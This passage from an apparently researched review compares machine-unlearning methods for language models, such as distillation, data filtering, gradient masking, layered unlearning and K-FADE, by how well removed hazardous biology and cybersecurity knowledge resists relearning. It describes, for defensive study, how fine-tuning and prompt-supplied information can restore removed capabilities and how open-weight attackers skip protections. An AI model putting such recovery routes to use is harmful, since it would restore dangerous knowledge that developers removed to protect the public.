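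Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use activations to estimate which part of a network's weights stores a whole concept. They borrow four criteria from research on memory traces. The part should be specific to the concept and reproduce the activations the concept normally evokes. Adding it to an untrained network should supply the knowledge, and removing it from a trained one should take the knowledge away. For each table of weights W, their estimate is

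W₊ = WΣ₊(Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹,

where Σ₊ summarizes the activations for the target concept and Σ₋ those for everything else. (They use a generalized inverse when an ordinary one does not exist.) If the target accounts for three-quarters of the activity along some direction, and the directions do not interact, the method assigns it three-quarters of the weights in that direction.

In an image classifier, removing the estimated trace of one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on accuracy for the others. Reactivation helps identify the trace, as it does when neuroscientists label engram cells. The selective loss of accuracy does not by itself show that the trace was erased, because the network might still relearn the class quickly.

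### Changing activations during training

Latent adversarial training reactivates an ability by changing the model's activations instead of the weights of a copy. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model produce the unwanted text. The developer then trains the model not to produce it even with that change in place. In symbols, the training solves

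min over θ of the max over δ of L(θ, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where h is the activation, δ the change, and ε the largest change allowed. L is high when the model produces the unwanted text.

In the two-number network, a change of 8 would move the gate from −4 to 4 and raise the gradient on v to 0.98. If the change were limited to 3, the gate would move only to −1, but the gradient would still rise to 0.27, about 15 times its dormant value. The model's own weights receive this gradient, so the developer doesn't have to worry about a copy becoming outdated.

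Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding this kind of training made unlearning more resistant to relearning. The result supports the general idea of editing knowledge while it is active, but it doesn't specifically support the dormant-circuit hypothesis, because the training also exposes the model to a wider range of internal states, which might make it more robust even if no circuit had been dormant.

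### Reactivation in brains and networks

The experiments on rats and networks follow a similar order, but the reactivation is supposed to do something different in each.

| | Fear memory in a rat | Knowledge in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivation | The rat hears the tone without a shock | A copy trains on the forget set, or the activations change |
| Proposed effect | Synapses become changeable | The gradient on the storing weights grows |
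| Intervention | A drug prevents restabilization | A calculated update changes the weights |
| Without the intervention | The memory stabilizes again | The stored weights stay as they were |
| Control without reactivation | The drug alone | The same unlearning without a retrained copy |

According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, a stable synapse resists amnesia-inducing drugs until a reminder destabilizes it. A neural network's weights have no such stable state, because a developer can set any of them to any value whether or not the network is using them. Reactivation only helps identify which weights to change and in which direction.

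In this respect, meta-unlearning resembles the search for engram cells more than it resembles destabilization. Researchers label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns because they can't otherwise tell which cells store the memory. Destabilization is supposed to solve a different problem, which would remain even if researchers knew exactly which synapses to target.

When an experimenter reminds a rat of something it fears, the reminder reactivates the original memory and can by itself start extinction or strengthen the fear. In meta-unlearning, the ability returns only in a copy of the network, so the developer can reactivate it as often as needed without strengthening it in the original.

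**Time window.** Anisomycin no longer caused amnesia when rats received it six hours after the reminder. A network has no window that closes after a fixed time. If nobody trains the model, a gradient calculated today will be just as useful next week. The closest counterpart is that a copy becomes more outdated the further the original's weights move.

**Prediction error.** In animals, surprise may determine whether a memory can change at all. A network's weights can change whatever the training error is, though the error determines the size and direction of the change, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Experimenters working with animals must choose a reminder that is neither too short nor too long, and choosing how long to train the copy is a roughly similar problem. Too little training may leave the circuit dormant in the copy, and too much may make the copy a poor guide to the original. Sondej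 and colleagues tried pulling the copy's weights slightly back towards the original's at each step, which helped greatly with Python but was unreliable on other data.

Running MUDMAN without the retrained copy is a control that corresponds to giving rats anisomycin without a reminder. The comparison was fair because each version used about the same amount of computation. The result was less clear than in the rats, since unlearning without reactivation still had some lasting effect and occasionally worked just as well. Another control would be to train the copy on unrelated text. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from using a different set of weights rather than from reactivating the target.

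No one seems to have directly tested a reconsolidation-style procedure in a neural network yet, though some AI researchers have borrowed the idea more loosely. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with a component called the ReconsolidationEngine. When the agent retrieves a stored fact, the component is meant to confirm it, edit it, add to it or store a new event, depending on the prediction error. This changes records in a database, not the weights of a network. Bering reports that in the working system, a mismatch with the database prevents the component from storing any of its events.

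Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, cite retrieval-extinction as support for their principle of "blur + reinforce". They blur the information to be removed by limiting how much a model's output reveals about it, and they reinforce the rest by preserving performance on the main task. Their method does not reactivate the information first, so its results cannot show whether reactivation helps. Retrieval-extinction is also weak support for the principle, since the largest attempt to repeat the original human experiment found no benefit.

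In a direct test, researchers could reactivate the target in the model itself by briefly training it on a few of the facts they want to remove. They would then apply a fixed unlearning procedure, either immediately or after different amounts of unrelated training. Control models would train only on unrelated facts before the same unlearning. If reactivation makes the edit more durable, the reactivated models should recover less of the removed knowledge in a separate-fact test, and this advantage should shrink as the delay grows. The brief training might also strengthen the target, so researchers would need to check that all the models gave correct answers equally rarely after unlearning, before relearning began.

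## Making removal last without reactivation

Reactivate-then-edit is worth its extra computation only if it makes removal last longer than other methods that use a similar amount. The most durable alternatives need a lot of training, but they don't require a developer to find the stored knowledge. The developer can copy a model's behaviour into new weights, keep the target material out of training, or confine what the model learns from it to weights that are easy to delete. Edits to a finished model take less computation but usually leave more of the knowledge in place, though one recent combination of methods has done well on a separate-fact test.

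### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The training reduces

D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token, q is the student's probability for it, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models agree exactly.

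In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model trained to match the outputs of one that never learned a skill can still relearn that skill quickly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an identical one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions until the two models' predictions hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two models that copied the oracle gave nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the difference in speed must have come from the weights they had before copying it.

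Developers rarely have an oracle, so the team used an unlearned model as the teacher. The fresh student trained on the same text as the original model, including the Korean, but copied only the teacher's poor predictions about it. It relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were similar when the team removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The test was demanding because the team tried ten learning rates for 500 steps and counted the best recovery at each point.

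The network with two adjustable numbers, whose output is v × sigmoid(b), shows why this could work. Suppose unlearning has left the teacher's v at 2 but nearly closed its gate (b = −4), so its output is 0.036. A student starting from v = 0 and b = 0 can match that output by raising v to about 0.07. Opening both gates then returns the teacher's output to nearly 2 but raises the student's to only about 0.07.

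Distillation into a fresh student takes about as many training steps as the original model did. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

W′ = (1 − α)W + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. For Korean, the trade was roughly linear. For arithmetic, there was little benefit until α reached about 0.55.

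At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding noise, and worked by itself. Uniform shrinkage is easy to reverse, so the durability presumably comes from the distillation that follows.

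The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model that people actually use. UNDO slowed its relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods achieved similar combinations of durability and general knowledge. The team suspects that it distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but testing it would require a much longer run.

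### Leaving the material out of training

A model that never learned something has nothing to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used WMDP's biology questions as a proxy for that knowledge.

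The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents. A gentler version sent some of them to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Anything they learned during fine-tuning was mostly new to them, apart from what the filter had missed.

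Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

Hazardous text is also hard to label accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer therefore has to discard useful text or let some dangerous text through.

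### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model on the target material but controls where the model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information between words) in every layer for the target material. Text labelled as target material can change only the weights in these parts. On text labelled as safe, the model trains with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

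The method can work even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, an unlabelled biology article also changes mainly those weights. In a test with English and Spanish stories, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, though it left the model somewhat worse at English.

The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than filtering did, but reaching that level took 6% more computation. To test relearning, they measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model.

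| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The model trained with the stricter filter is close to a never-taught baseline. By Ebbinghaus's formula, the RMU model's savings were (92 − 13)/92, or about 0.86, and SGTM's were zero. Removing medicine and chemistry may have made biology harder to learn, but RMU's savings would still be 0.85 if the baseline were the model trained with only biology removed.

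The Wikipedia model was about 27 times smaller than those in the filtering experiment, so the result may not hold for large models. It is encouraging that less of the target leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to memorized passages, giving them their own part of each MLP. Both methods require developers to decide before training what they might later want to remove, so neither helps with a model that already exists.

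### Making suppression harder to undo

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary unlearning creates an inhibitor, a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on a few facts from the set would disable the inhibitor, and the rest would come back. This would explain why Deeb and Roger recovered facts that they had left out of their retraining.

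Layered unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors. The developer divides the forget set into parts A, B and C, then trains the model first to unlearn A while keeping B and C, next to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. The inhibitor from the first stage has to be specific to A, because that stage also trains the model to keep B and C. If someone later retrains the model on B, A should stay suppressed. Retraining on A, however, disables every inhibitor, since they all cover A.

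In a small classifier, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

The language-model results are less clear. The team made Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP questions in three parts, using either RMU or SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. With RMU, retraining on C brought accuracy on A back to 43% after ordinary unlearning but only 26%, about chance, after layered unlearning. Layering did worse in the other direction, where retraining on A brought accuracy on C back to 50%, compared with 45% after ordinary unlearning. The averages below cover all six ways of retraining on one part and testing another.

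| Method | Accuracy after retraining on questions | Accuracy after retraining on documents |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% |

Layering hardly helped RMU against an attacker who used documents, but it lowered SimNPO's average by about nine points whether the attacker used documents or questions. Qian and colleagues suggest that documents may restore a model's internal representations more directly than questions do. A developer could use the one-way protection by putting the most dangerous material in the first part. But every stage needs careful tuning, and the model has to learn to distinguish every pair of parts, which means 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten.

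*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a more direct way to protect suppression. The developer trains a temporary copy of the model on the forget set and finds the gates that open as the copy learns. In the model to be released, the method pushes the inputs to those gates far below zero, where the gates pass on little or no gradient. Like meta-unlearning, this method uses a retrained copy, but it aims to close the gates rather than edit what lies behind them. Old knowledge could survive there, as it might behind the neurons that MUDMAN switches off.

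### Avoiding the changes that relearning reverses

Relearning mostly reverses changes along the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, as Xiao and colleagues found. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes those directions before it calculates the unlearning loss:

h′ = h − Σ (h · v)v,

where h is the activation and the sum covers the main directions v, including the direction of the average activation. If the first coordinate of the activation (5, 1) is a main direction, the loss sees only (0, 1), and unlearning has to work on the smaller part.

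The team combined MCU with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes the dominant components from the weight updates. The figures below come from a separate-fact test on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing gives 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The basic method, MLP breaking, trains the outputs of the MLP layers to be perpendicular to their original values.

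| Method | Cybersecurity after relearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% |

These are unusually good results for an edit to a finished model. Assuming that a model never taught the material could only guess, the corrected recovery with both methods is about 20% for cybersecurity and 4% for biology. General knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from CIR, and MCU had little effect without it.

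Xiao's team emphasizes how much accuracy rises during relearning. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR cut that rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. This comparison overstates MCU's contribution. CIR alone had pushed accuracy down to 20.2%, below chance, so part of the rise that followed was only a return to guessing. Adding MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by 5.6 points.

The choice of directions seems to matter. When the researchers removed the same number of random or middling directions instead, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. The number removed can matter too. For biology, removing two directions left accuracy at 36.7%, worse than removing none, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%. A developer would need relearning tests to find a good setting.

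MCU also reduced the gap in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. An attacker may still only need to train for longer, since under the researchers' formula, relearning along minor directions is slow but not impossible. The researchers argue that relearning would fail however long it lasted, because the gradients from different examples cancel out along these directions, but their argument is theoretical and based on a simplified model.

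### Reapplying an edit

An edit can leave the rest of a model almost untouched and still come undone. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, change the weights by

δ = ηG⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient that makes the forget set less likely, η is the step size, and G measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's outputs on the retain set. Suppose g is (1, 1), and the retain set is sensitive to the first weight (4) but not the second (0.25). The step is then proportional to (0.25, 4), so nearly all the change goes into the second weight. An ordinary gradient step with the same effect on the forget set would disturb the retained outputs about 4.5 times as much.

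The method, K-FADE, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did, and changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions much less. But when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, nearly all the biology knowledge came back, and none of the methods they tested prevented this. Wikipedia text alone was enough to restore the models unlearned with RMU and with another established method. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia text but not against biology papers, even harmless ones.

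McKinney and colleagues found a partial remedy. The developer saves the difference between the unlearned and original weights, then adds it to the model again after fine-tuning:

W_new = W_fine-tuned + (W_unlearned − W_original).

This lowered biology accuracy again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and worked better with K-FADE's edit than with the other edits. It takes almost no compute, so a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could do it every time. It wouldn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker would skip the last step.

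*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), another recent method, has the same weakness. It stops training the model to forget a word once the model is uncertain enough about it, and repairs the retained knowledge before every forgetting step. BLADE did better than its competitors on most standard benchmarks and resisted several attacks that only use prompts, but it did worse when the researchers retrained the model on the forget set. They suspect that it does only just enough to hide the target. It also makes all its changes in a small set of added weights, and Hu's team found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse.

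### Comparing the methods

The figures in the table below can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differed. Lee's team tried ten learning rates and kept the result most favorable to the attacker, while McKinney's team used one learning rate for 200 steps. Some tests involved retraining on the whole forget set, and others held some facts out. The results are also in units that can't be converted into each other, such as tokens (92 million) and accuracy (31.6%).

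Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. SGTM and the combination of MCU with CIR each held up much better than RMU in their own experiments, and unlearning with distillation did better than the same unlearning alone. None of these experiments included MUDMAN, so nobody knows whether editing a reactivated copy would last longer than CIR, which also works on a finished model but needs no copy.

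| Method | Retraining needed | Relearning test | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a fresh student | About as much as the original training | 500 steps on the forget set, best of ten learning rates | At best, close to a model trained on filtered data |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% of full retraining | The same | About the same as a model trained on filtered data |
| Data filtering | Training from scratch | Up to 10,000 steps on biology text | Slow; resistance lasted over ten times longer than with earlier methods |
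| SGTM | Training from scratch, plus 6% | Biology text until the model matched an ordinary one | Complete after 92 million tokens (RMU: 13 million) |
| Layered RMU | None | One part of the forget set, tested on another | 26–50% accuracy with questions, 36–54% with documents |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | None | Separate facts | 31.6% accuracy in cybersecurity, 26.4% in biology |
| K-FADE | None | 200 steps on general text, biology papers or part of the forget set | Nearly complete on biology text; reapplying the edit partly reversed it |
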